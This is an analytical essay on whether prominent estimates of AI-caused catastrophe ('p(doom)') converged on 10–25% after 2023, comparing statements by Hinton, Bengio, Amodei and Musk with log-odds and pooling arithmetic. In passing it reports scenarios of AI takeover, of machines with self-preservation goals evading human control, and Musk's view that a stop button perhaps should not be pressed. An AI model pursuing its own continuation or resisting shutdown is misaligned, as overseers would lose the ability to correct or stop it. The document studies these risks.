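# Did prominent estimates of AI catastrophe converge on 10–25% after 2023?

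## What the claim says and how it can be tested

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable, irreversible loss. People give it as a percentage, based mostly on judgement because there are no past cases to count. Several of the best-known people in AI have named figures between 10% and 25%. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cited estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Other views fall far outside that range. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks catastrophe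 is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Opinion may have settled on 10–25% after 2023, as readers of many such articles may conclude, but quotations alone can't establish this. The speakers are not all estimating the same thing, and the set of quotations can change without any speaker changing their mind.

### From forum comment to dictionary

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" seems to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, which values explicit reasoning about probabilities. Tyler meant the end of the world in general, and he wondered why people had so consistently overestimated its probability. One of his guesses was that frightening numbers attract attention. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes the term as an inside joke in its early years. It contrasts the modern estimates with the work of John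 Graunt, who in 1662 worked out Londoners' chances of survival from parish death records that anyone could check.

The p(doom) joke spread in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and within months Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, were warning the public about AI. By December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) described the term as "apparently sweeping the tech world". General news outlets took longer to pick it up. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios counted over 110 million views of the post on X. His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Two months later, KSL's *Collins Dictionary chooses 'mogging' as its 2026 word of the year* (2026) reported that Collins had put "P(doom)" on its list of notable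 new words. Oxford University Press shortlisted "doomerism" that month, and Hindustan Times' *Oxford’s 2026 Word of the Year shortlist features ‘slopaganda’, ‘doomerism’* (2026) reported the publisher's observation that use of the word had been growing since 2022.

These sources define AI catastrophe differently. Business Insider wrote of AI "destroying humanity". Crouse (2025), in *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction*, wrote of "a species-wide catastrophe", and Collins used the collapse of human civilization, which many people might survive.

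### What counts as doom

Three outcomes need to be distinguished. Extinction means that no humans are left. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but never again decide their own future. In an AI takeover, AI systems govern the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping people; this is one route to disempowerment, and it may or may not kill anyone. Amodei gave 25% to "things go really, really badly", which could mean any of these or something milder. Many of the figures draw on an older and broader concept, existential risk. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, used the term for threats that could cause our extinction "or destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life". *Taboo P(doom)*, a LessWrong post, objects that such a broad definition makes one number cover both a world where literally everyone dies and a world where everyone born lives very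 well but humanity misses nearly all the value it could have created.

Estimates for these outcomes are not interchangeable, because the outcomes overlap but are not the same, and one person may give them very different odds. Someone who thinks extinction is 15% likely must think existential catastrophe is at least 15% likely, but a 25% chance of things going really badly implies very little about extinction. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, is the clearest case. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quoted his "10-20 percent" for a takeover with many or most humans dead. In April 2023, after people had misread numbers he gave on a podcast, Christiano published a breakdown: 22% for an AI takeover, 11% for most humans dying because of one, 20% for most humans dying for any reason within ten years of powerful AI, and 46%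 for humanity irreversibly messing up its future in those ten years. Three of the four lie between 10% and 25%, and the last is nearly double the upper limit. Combining outcomes can also move an estimate into the range. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, by a critic of the pessimists, gives 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone and about 8% for AI leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Each figure is below 10%, but their sum is slightly above it.

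Time limits and conditions cause the same problem. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the events that people have in mind: AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most tasks), or shortly after superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 40% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, and sees no other danger from AI. That person can truthfully answer "40%" if they take the question to assume that superintelligence arrives, or "20%" (0.5 × 0.4) if they don't.

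A comment under King's post imagines two people who both expect AI to disempower humanity but not to kill everyone. They still argue over 90% and 5%, because one is giving the chance of disempowerment and the other the chance of extinction. People can just as easily seem to agree when they don't, which matters more here, since two people who both say 15% may hold views with almost nothing in common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic voices in the field, similarly complains in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* that people with the same number "may have wildly different models" of how events would go. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* accordingly warns against directly comparing the figures it collects.

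### Three senses of convergence

Stated with some care, the claim is that after 2023 prominent people's estimates of p(doom) drew closer together, and that they did so around a band from 10% to 25%, ends included. Convergence in the strict sense is a fall over time in the spread of estimates, either among the same people or among comparable samples. It differs from clustering, in which many estimates lie close together at one date, whether or not anyone moved to get there. In ordinary talk, "opinion is converging on 10–25%" can mean any of these:

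1. *Narrowing*: the spread of estimates among everyone fell.
2. *Movement*: individuals who had been outside the band moved towards it.
3. *Quotation*: figures inside the band came to make up more of what journalists and list-makers repeat.

The best evidence of convergence would be a survey that asks the same question of the same kind of people in, say, 2023 and 2026 and finds the answers closer together the second time. A spread that stayed the same or grew would refute the claim. The answers would also have to gather around 10–25%, because they could converge on 3% or 60% instead.

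Movement can be tested by comparing pairs of dated statements by the same person. If the claim is true, more people should have entered the band than left it, and those still outside should have moved closer to it. The claim fails if most people repeated their old figure, or if as many left as entered. The statements in each pair must concern the same outcome, time limit and condition, and give the same kind of estimate. An independent impression is the probability a person reaches from the arguments alone, while an all-things-considered estimate also gives weight to other people's opinions. The post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* gives 42.22% as its author's independent impression and 17.42% as the all-things-considered estimate. Someone with two such estimates could appear to enter the band just by switching from reporting the first to reporting the second.

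Estimates can also move without getting closer together. If alarming news multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor, and that took one person from 2% to 15%, it would take another from 15% to about 60%. The first would have entered the 10–25% band and the second would have left it, but the ratio between their odds would be unchanged.

Quotation is a claim about the press and list-makers. A count of the figures in each year's news stories would confirm it if the share inside the band rose faster than the share of people who hold such figures. A flat share, or one that only kept pace with opinion, would count against it. Editorial choice can make a large difference. The two articles that open this section both appeared in Axios in the same week. One put names only to figures that lie in the band or begin at its lower edge, though it mentioned that some estimates are far higher. The other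 also named Yampolskiy and LeCun. The estimates would seem much closer together to a reader of the first article than to a reader of the second.

### Measuring the spread

The mean is a poor summary of estimates like these. If one person answers 0.01% and another answers 99.9%, the mean is about 50%, which neither believes. Extreme answers have less effect on the median, the value with half the answers above it and half below. The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers, is the natural measure of spread. The share of estimates inside the 10–25% band tests the claim most directly, but it is crude. Someone who moves from 10% to 9% is no longer counted, and someone who answers "5–50%" covers the whole band without having settled on it.

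Then there is the question of scale. On an ordinary percentage axis 0.01% and 0.1% are the same dot, although the second person thinks catastrophe ten times as likely. One of King's commenters makes the point that probability is a geometric scale: an order of magnitude either way from 10% covers about 1% to 50%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, put this into a formula:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

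For 10%, the odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111, and the natural logarithm of the odds is −2.2. The log odds are −1.1 for 25%, 0 for 50%, −9.2 for 0.01% and +6.9 for 99.9%. The 10–25% band is therefore 1.1 units wide, about half the 2.3-unit distance from 0.01% to 0.1%.

The choice of scale can reverse a verdict. Let two people start at 0.01% and 20% and later report 1% and 50%. The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 49, which looks like polarisation. In log-odds it has shrunk from 7.8 to 4.6. Neither reading is wrong, but someone who reports only one of them is leaving out half the story. (A flat 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so a single such answer ruins a mean on this scale; the interquartile range survives a few of them.)

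Log-odds also help to judge how large a change must be to be meaningful. Christiano has remarked that he might say 33% one day, 50% the next and 66% on another, usually without any new evidence. The range from 33% to 66% spans about 1.4 units, more than the 10–25% band does. If other people's estimates vary as much as his, a shift from 30% to 20% between two interviews is weak evidence that the speaker's thinking changed.

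A change in who is on the list can distort all of these measures. In an invented example, a list has six people with estimates of 0.01%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 90% and 99.9%. Some years later, its compiler adds eight more people, with estimates of 10%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 15%, 20%, 20% and 25%. These eight had held their views from the start, and the original six have not changed theirs.

| | Original six | All fourteen |
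|---|---|---|
| Median | 35% | 17.5% |
| Interquartile range | 5% to 90% | 10% to 25% |
| Width of that range in log-odds | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Inside the band | 1 of 6 | 9 of 14 |
| People who changed their estimate | – | 0 |

In this example, every measure of spread falls sharply and the middle half of the answers now runs exactly from 10% to 25%, even though nobody changed their estimate. Comparing the same people at both dates avoids this problem, and here it would show no change in spread. Where that isn't possible, the next best option is to compare two samples drawn in the same way from the same population. A list of famous people's estimates provides neither comparison, because people get onto it by saying something that others found worth repeating.

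### Four candidate explanations

If the figures do cluster in the band, shared evidence, anchoring, social conformity or a selection effect could explain it. Shared evidence would mean that many people changed their estimates because they met the same facts or arguments, such as GPT-4's abilities, at about the same time. Anchoring means that a number people have already encountered pulls their later estimates towards it. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that authors who publish only the lower bound of their estimate leave readers "anchored to the lowest number". Social conformity means moving a stated view towards other people's, either because they hold it or because disagreeing has bad consequences. A selection effect comes from whom pollsters ask and whom journalists and list-makers include, and it doesn't require anyone to change their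 mind.

More than one of these explanations could be true, but they predict different things. Shared evidence should change people's estimates whether or not they have heard anyone else's. Anchoring should weaken when the question includes no figure. Conformity should make people's public estimates differ from their private ones, or their all-things-considered estimates differ from their independent impressions. If selection produced the cluster, the cluster should fade when the same people are followed over time.

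## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. Reporters have often asked them for numbers, so any move towards 10–25% after 2023 ought to show in their estimates. Their best-known figures fall within that range, but Hinton has also said that his own view is far higher than the figure he usually gives, and Bengio's 20% comes from one interview in July 2023.

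### What Hinton has said, and when

In March 2023 Hinton wouldn't give a figure. When Brook Silva-Braga of CBS asked him for the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed, put them somewhere between 0 and 100%, and added, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." News articles repeated the phrase, often without its context. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* (2023), a forum post, gives that context and concludes that Hinton might or might not put the risk above 1%, which seems right. Hinton had just been talking about what Vladimir Putin would do with autonomous weapons, and he was worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible". He was clearer about timing, saying that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less.

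In May 2024 Hinton told the journalist Nicholas Thompson, at the AI for Good conference, that he had become "acutely aware" of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023, while trying to run language models on low-power hardware. He had concluded that digital systems have an advantage no brain can match, because many identical copies can each learn from different data and then combine what they have learned. He seems to have reached this argument through his own work. Soon afterwards, around March 2023, he talked to researchers who were already scared, and they encouraged him to go public, according to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024).

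On 26 December 2024, BBC Radio 4 asked Hinton whether anything had changed since an earlier estimate. He said not really, and gave 10–20%. Okezone's *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (2024) reports that another guest, the politician Sajid Javid, remarked that the estimate had gone up. The press also treated it as an increase. Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* gave 10–20% as the chance of human extinction within three decades, and contrasted it with an earlier 10% for "a catastrophic outcome". That outcome may be broader than extinction, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Hinton had also already used the 10–20% range at a question session in June.

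Hinton repeated his estimate through 2025 and kept playing down its precision. On CBS he gave a 10–20% chance of AI taking control, said that he unfortunately agreed with Elon Musk on this, and called the estimate a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. In June, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he spoke instead of the chance that AI would wipe us out and said his figure was "just gut", according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). In July, Thompson suggested about 20% within 20 years, and Hinton agreed, "more or less". They clarified that this meant a 20% chance that AI would kill everyone, not a certainty that it would kill a fifth of humanity, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

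A chronology of Hinton's estimates probably shouldn't include one from the August 2025 Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. Egan's CNN report on his appearance, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, mentions 10–20% only as something Hinton "has warned in the past". Egan mainly reports Hinton's idea, presented on stage, for giving AI systems maternal instincts. Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity* says Hinton estimated 10–20% while "speaking at the Ai4 conference", and the summary above the article rounds this up to 20%. Anyone counting press mentions would find a new estimate there, though Egan's report gives no sign that Hinton made one.

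The range still hadn't changed in 2026. Hinton appeared on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026) on 12 August. Scribner gives his latest estimate as 10–20% and quotes him telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In September he told BBC Newsnight that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt* summarised an autumn interview with the Austrian newspaper Die Presse in which he put humanity's chances of survival at 80–90%, which again implies a 10–20% risk.

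| Date | Setting | Outcome | Time limit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS | AI wipes out humanity | none | "not inconceivable" |
| Before December 2024 | Earlier estimate, as reported later | Catastrophic outcome | – | 10% |
| June 2024 | METR question session | Existential threat | none | Over 50% (own view); 10–20% (allowing for others) |
| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4 | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
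| 2025 | CBS | AI takes control | none | 10–20% |
| June 2025 | *The Diary of a CEO* | AI wipes us out | none | 10–20% |
| July 2025 | AI for Good | AI kills everyone | 20 years | About 20% |
| August 2026 | CNN | Doom, unspecified | none | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | BBC Newsnight | AI kills everyone | 10 years | 10% |
| Autumn 2026 | Die Presse | Humanity survives | none | 80–90% |

The outcomes and time limits in the table vary a good deal, but the public figure hardly varies, which is strange if we take the figures literally. If the danger were the same every year, 20% over thirty years would mean about 0.7% a year, and 20% over twenty years about 1.1% a year. At the second rate, the risk over thirty years would be 28%, which is above the band. Hinton's answers could still be consistent if most of the danger came early. But he told Thompson in 2025 that things were probably getting worse,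 and he kept giving the same range.

I don't think he was recalculating each time.

That autumn, Hinton told journalists in Vienna that deniers put the probability of extinction at zero, doomsayers put it at 99%, and "reasonable people" like him see a significant probability. News' *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports him saying that his figure makes clear that the possibility is serious, and also means that we will probably be fine if we do the right thing. This suggests that he uses the number to make both points, which he couldn't do with a very low or very high one, whatever the time limit.

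### "More than 50%"

The most revealing entry in the table is from a June 2024 question session at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He said a plausible figure that took into account "the opinions of everybody I know" was 10–20%.

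In the terms introduced earlier, the higher number is Hinton's independent impression and the lower one is his all-things-considered estimate. People deciding what to do about AI should use an all-things-considered estimate, since others may have noticed something important. But the independent impression shows how the arguments look to Hinton himself, and it is well outside the band. In log-odds, even the top of his public range is further from 50% than the top of the band is from the bottom.

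It is somewhat unclear how much weight the higher number deserves. At the same session Hinton described himself as slightly depressive and said that "we haven't got a clue, so 50% is a good number". He added that other people think we do have some clue, so he moderates it to 10–20%. An estimate of 50% that expresses ignorance is weak evidence, because it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Each outcome gets a half if the options are doom and no doom, but a third if they are extinction, disempowerment and a good future. Ignorance alone would give Hinton every reason to defer to people who claim to know more, but he has other reasons for worry, such as how rarely a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. He also said *more* than 50%, which doesn't fit perfectly with his remark that 50% is a good number.

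It is also unclear whether Hinton believes the lower figure or merely says it. "I don't say that" suggests he is withholding his real opinion, perhaps to remain credible, while "I moderate that" suggests he changed his estimate because others disagree. The second reading has more support, because he reasoned in much the same way on *The Diary of a CEO*, where he called LeCun's and Yudkowsky's positions both extreme and said he would bet on something in between. But on that podcast, as The Singju Post records, he also gave a reason for 10–20% that concerns AI itself rather than other people's opinions: we are still the ones making these systems, and "we're pretty ingenious".

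Later sources have quoted the two halves of the METR statement separately. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, quotes the part about more than 50% and omits the 10–20%. Okezone and Egan give only the lower figure. Hinton could therefore appear as a pessimist in one list and a moderate in another, based on opinions he expressed within a few sentences of each other.

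### How pooling gets from 55% to 10–20%

Hinton hasn't published a formula, and he may not have one. Still, an illustration shows how much weight on other people's views it would take to get from his impression to his public range. A common way to pool two estimates is to take a weighted average of their log-odds, where w is the weight on one's own view:

pooled log-odds = w × (own log-odds) + (1 − w) × (others' log-odds)

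Let his own view be 55%, which is +0.20 in log-odds, and let everyone else be at 5%, which is −2.94. With equal weights the average is −1.37, or about 20%. If his own view gets only a quarter of the weight, the result is −2.16, or about 10%. These invented inputs reproduce the ends of his range, but the method matters as well. A plain average of the percentages gives higher answers:

| Weight on own view (55%) | Averaging log-odds | Averaging percentages |
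|---|---|---|
| All | 55% | 55% |
| Half | 20% | 30% |
| A quarter | 10% | 17.5% |
| None | 5% | 5% |

If Hinton started at 55% and averaged that equally with other people's estimates in log-odds, a result of 10–20% would imply that he thinks their estimates are between about 1% and 5%.

Averaging log-odds is sensitive to extreme opinions, and to mistakes about them. At METR, Hinton apparently described Yudkowsky's confidence in doom as 99.999%. *If Anyone Builds It* corrects him in a footnote, calling that an insane degree of confidence. If nine people estimate 5% and one estimates 95%, the average of their log-odds corresponds to 8.7%. If the tenth person's estimate is mistakenly recorded as 99.999%, it corresponds to 18.3%. The same mistake moves a plain average of the percentages only from 14% to 14.5%.

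### When deferring is reasonable

It can be right to move toward the views of people who disagree with you. In a well-known example from the philosopher David Christensen, friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while another gets $45. If the two have been equally good at sums in the past, neither has grounds to assume that the other made the mistake, and both should become much less sure. Philosophers call people with about the same information and about the same skill in judging it epistemic peers. Christensen holds that a peer's disagreement is itself evidence that you have made a mistake. The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that following this view can mean discarding good reasoning. If one friend did the sum correctly, the evidence still supports that answer, and the other friend's mistake shouldn't count for as much.

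The case for deference is weaker here than at the restaurant, where the diners can use a calculator and remember earlier bills. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes. Hinton knows that LeCun, his former postdoc, is his peer on neural networks, but he can infer little from this about which of them is better at judging the chance of extinction. The case for deference still has some force, because Hinton has no record either.

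Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem seems to require more than Christensen does. Suppose two people start with the same prior probabilities and correctly update them, by Bayes' rule, on whatever each has learned. Suppose also that their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Aumann proved that the two numbers must then be equal, even if neither person has told the other their evidence. Hinton and LeCun each know roughly what the other thinks and still disagree, so at least one condition fails for them. The shared prior is an obvious candidate, since with no past cases to learn from, two sensible people could start with very different probabilities.

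The theorem also doesn't justify averaging people's estimates. Suppose two people both start at 10%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 20%. The average is 20%. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 2.25, from 1/9 to 1/4, so someone who had both pieces and took them to be independent would multiply twice and arrive at 36%. If everyone Hinton knows had good and separate reasons for worry, learning those reasons might therefore raise his estimate above all of theirs.

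Whether Hinton's deference was reasonable therefore depends on whose opinions he took into account and how those people formed them. "Everybody I know" is not a random sample. It includes LeCun, the researchers who urged Hinton to speak out, and Bengio, whose views on the dangers Hinton described in May 2024 as "very similar" to his own. If some of these people had already adjusted their views to take account of one another's, or of Hinton's, he was counting the same opinions more than once.

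### What the listener can't see

A listener who hears only "10–20%" faces the same problem. The natural way to use expert testimony is to treat each expert as a separate witness and then weigh their views. In the earlier illustration, Hinton's own view is 55%, the other camp's is 5%, and he reports the pooled 20%. A listener who doesn't know that the 20% is already pooled might average it with the other camp's 5% and get about 10%. This gives Hinton's own view a quarter of the weight and the other camp's three quarters, even though the listener meant to weigh them equally.

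Widespread deference would also make opinion look more settled than it is. Suppose four experts have independent impressions of 1%, 5%, 55% and 95%. If each moves halfway, in log-odds, towards the group's average, which corresponds to 25%, they will report about 5%, 12%, 39% and 72%. The spread in log-odds will have halved and one expert will have entered the 10–25% band. Surveys taken before and after would show convergence in the strict sense, although none of the experts had learned anything about AI.

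By Hinton's own account, at least one prominent estimate inside the band came about in this way. This is the milder form of social conformity, which doesn't require fear of the consequences of dissent. His statement doesn't show that he moved into the band after 2023. His earlier estimate of 10% was already at the band's lower edge, and the view he reported as his own in June 2024 was far above the band.

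### How Bengio arrived at 20%

Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and then needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass humans, according to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), he argued that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention because the loss could be so large. He also wanted to clarify the arguments for himself, since he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

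Bengio's reasons overlapped with Hinton's. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that advances in AI had led him, Hinton and LeCun to revise their estimates of when machines would reach human levels of broad competence, which people had thought was decades or even centuries away (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). All three revised their timelines because of the same advances, yet LeCun still thought catastrophe very unlikely. Puzzled by this split, Bengio asked in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* how generally rational colleagues with shared humanist values could disagree so strongly. He looked for part of the answer in psychology, starting with his own, and called for more humility.

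That same July, Bengio told ABC News in Australia that there was "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Unlike Hinton, he explained where his figure came from. Global Democracy (2023) repeats two of his inputs, a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade and a greater than 50% likelihood that AI or the people using it would then turn it against humanity at scale. Multiplied together, these give more than 25%. His estimate was lower because he also allowed for the chance of holding off such attacks, which he thought was good but not 100%, "maybe 50 per cent".

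With that step the calculation works, provided that the vague middle input is high enough:

- at 50%, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%;
- at 80%, it is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20%;
- at 100%, it is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 25%.

His 20% is consistent with his inputs if "greater than 50%" meant about 80%. The ABC described these as only some of his inputs, so he may have reasoned a little differently. Any value above 50% for the middle step gives an answer between 12.5% and 25%, inside the band. The other two inputs are both 50%, which is what people usually say when they don't know. Anyone who breaks catastrophe into two or three steps and gives each a 50% chance will get 25% or 12.5%. People could therefore reach the band independently and without much evidence, just by being equally unsure about a similar chain of events.

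Bengio's 20% and Hinton's 10–20% are also estimates of different things. Bengio's is for a catastrophe that follows from human-level AI arriving within a decade, and he based it on his own judgements. Hinton's, in the BBC version, is for extinction within thirty years, and he adjusted it heavily for other people's views. Before that adjustment, Hinton's estimate was over 50%, compared with Bengio's 20%, although Hinton says the two of them see the dangers in very similar ways.

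### Bengio since 2023

Bengio's later warnings have been at least as grave, but the press has reported several of them without a percentage. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI systems that are safe by default. That October he told the Wall Street Journal that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could threaten humanity with extinction within a decade, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that dangerous models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that testimony, along with his description of the current path as "playing Russian roulette with humanity". (One loaded chamber in six would make 17%, but he was surely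 not offering an estimate.)

A few interviews and hearings are not enough to conclude that Bengio has stopped giving numbers. He may have decided that a percentage distracts from the argument in his FAQ, which holds even if the probability is small. He may also prefer to keep a personal guess out of the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs. Both explanations are speculative. *If Anyone Builds It* still cites his 20% estimate, dated 2023. Without a second dated figure for the same outcome, we can't tell whether he has moved towards the middle of the band, out of it, or not at all.

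## Heads of AI companies

Two heads of AI companies have discussed their odds of catastrophe repeatedly since 2023, so their estimates can be compared over time, unlike Bengio's single figure. They are Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owns xAI. Most other company heads have never given a usable number, but journalists quote Amodei and Musk so often that heads of AI companies in general can seem to favour 10–25%.

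### Amodei's 10–25%, then 25%

In 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that he put the "chance that something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quoted the remark on 17 October and called it recent. A catastrophe on that scale could leave billions of people alive, and his wording doesn't specify whether AI systems or the people using them would cause it. Some people who say that opinion has settled on 10–25% may be remembering Amodei's estimate, since his range is exactly the same.

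Two years later, Amodei gave a more exact number for a vaguer outcome. At a summit in Washington in September 2025, Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei asked him for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Taken literally, these figures leave no chance of an outcome in between, though he presumably doesn't believe that. Reporters also interpreted the bad outcome differently. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, while TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took his phrase to also cover badly misused AI and threats to societal systems.

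Amodei may have become a little more worried between the two interviews, but the figures are weak evidence of it. The midpoint of 10–25% in log-odds is about 16%, and going from there to 25% is a shift of 0.55 units. Christiano's estimates vary by more than twice that from one day to the next. Axios also noted that Amodei had given 25% before, so he seems to have been repeating an earlier estimate. In any case, he was already in the 10–25% range in 2023, so he can't count as someone who moved into it later.

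By September 2026, Amodei had stopped giving a probability. When Anderson Cooper of CNN asked him the chance of AI killing all humans, he said that he "used to talk in that way" because it was an easy way to say that things might go wrong. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* quotes him as adding that the chance is "not all that high", and that "a 10% chance" sounds like a roll of the dice. The 10% was an example of the phrasing he now avoids, not a new estimate. He said the risk is very low if the industry takes the right paths but could be higher than 10% if it takes the wrong ones, as Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* also reported. He doesn't appear to have given a new figure since September 2025.

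His two ways of talking are compatible, because an overall probability is an average over the paths:

overall risk = P(wrong path) × risk on the wrong path + P(right path) × risk on the right path

If the risk is 40% on the wrong path and 2% on the right one, someone who thinks the industry has a 20% chance of taking the wrong path should put the overall risk at about 10%. Someone who thinks that chance is 60% should put it at about 25%. They agree about how dangerous the technology is, but their estimates fall at opposite ends of the 10–25% range because they disagree about how companies and governments will behave. Amodei's own view is more complicated, since he also told Cooper that going too slowly would leave "the wrong people" in charge of AI and make the risk very high.

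### Musk's figures

Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and called it a greater threat than nuclear weapons in 2018, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*. He began giving percentages for the risk only after he founded xAI in 2023.

| Date | Setting | Outcome | Time limit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | AI ends humanity | none | 10% or 20% |
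| October 2024 | Investment conference in Riyadh | AI "goes bad" | none | 10–20% |
| March 2025 | Interview with Senator Ted Cruz | Annihilation | 5–10 years | 20%, maybe 10% |
| 2025 | X Takeover event | "Like Terminator" | none | 10% |
| July 2026 | The Economist | End of civilisation | none | 10–20%, perhaps only the interviewer's words |

Damian Reilly quotes both the Riyadh remark and the answer to Cruz in The Spectator. The outcomes in the table range from extinction to the vaguer outcome of AI going bad, and only the answer to Cruz included a deadline. At the X Takeover event, Musk cited his own earlier estimate: "I think I said I think it's 80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome," according to the transcript in Gigafact's *Elon Musk*. That leaves the familiar 10–20%.

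It isn't clear that the last row contains an estimate by Musk. Garcia (2026), in *Elon Musk on AI*, dates the interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor, to 23 July. IBTimes UK reports that Musk repeated his earlier range, but according to Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026), the interviewer asked whether the risk of killer robots ending civilisation was still 10–20%, and Musk didn't deny it. If Sina is right, the interviewer supplied the range. In September, TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reported the same range as something Cruz had heard from Musk, who had said it to Cruz on television the year before.

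Musk's 2026 remarks about humans losing control are much more alarming than his percentage. He told The Economist that humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years. NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade* quotes his reasoning that if AI surpasses us by far more than we surpass chimpanzees, "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge". But he thought the more likely result was "incredible abundance for all", and that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it".

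Musk's estimate is in the 10–25% band only because he doesn't count losing control to AI as doom, provided that the AI systems in charge treat us well. Many safety researchers would call that future a catastrophe, because it looks like permanent disempowerment. Musk didn't say that the loss of control would be permanent, but he compared our position to that of chimpanzees, which have no prospect of taking over. If we count disempowerment as doom, his p(doom) would be well over 50%.

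In September 2026, someone at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles asked him whether we would all be dead in ten years. He replied that we will all die someday anyway, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. He added that the risk would grow unless companies took more safety measures, and proposed that leading companies test one another's models before release.

### How Musk and Hinton came to cite each other

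At the Abundance Summit in Silicon Valley on 19 March 2024, Musk said there was some chance that AI would end humanity. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* quotes him as saying "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton that it's about 10% or 20%", followed by "or something like that". He didn't explain how he arrived at the figure, according to The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity*, which drew on Business Insider's report.

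Thirteen months later, in the CBS interview that Fortune reported, Hinton gave his usual estimate of 10–20% and cited Musk in turn: "I'm in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk on this."

So each man has cited the other in support of the same range. A reader who saw only the 2024 remark would think Musk had checked his view against an expert's, and one who saw only the 2025 remark would think Hinton had reached his figure independently and regretted that Musk shared it. But neither had offered 10–20% as his own calculation, since Musk credited it to Hinton, and Hinton's own view was above 50% before he allowed for other people's.

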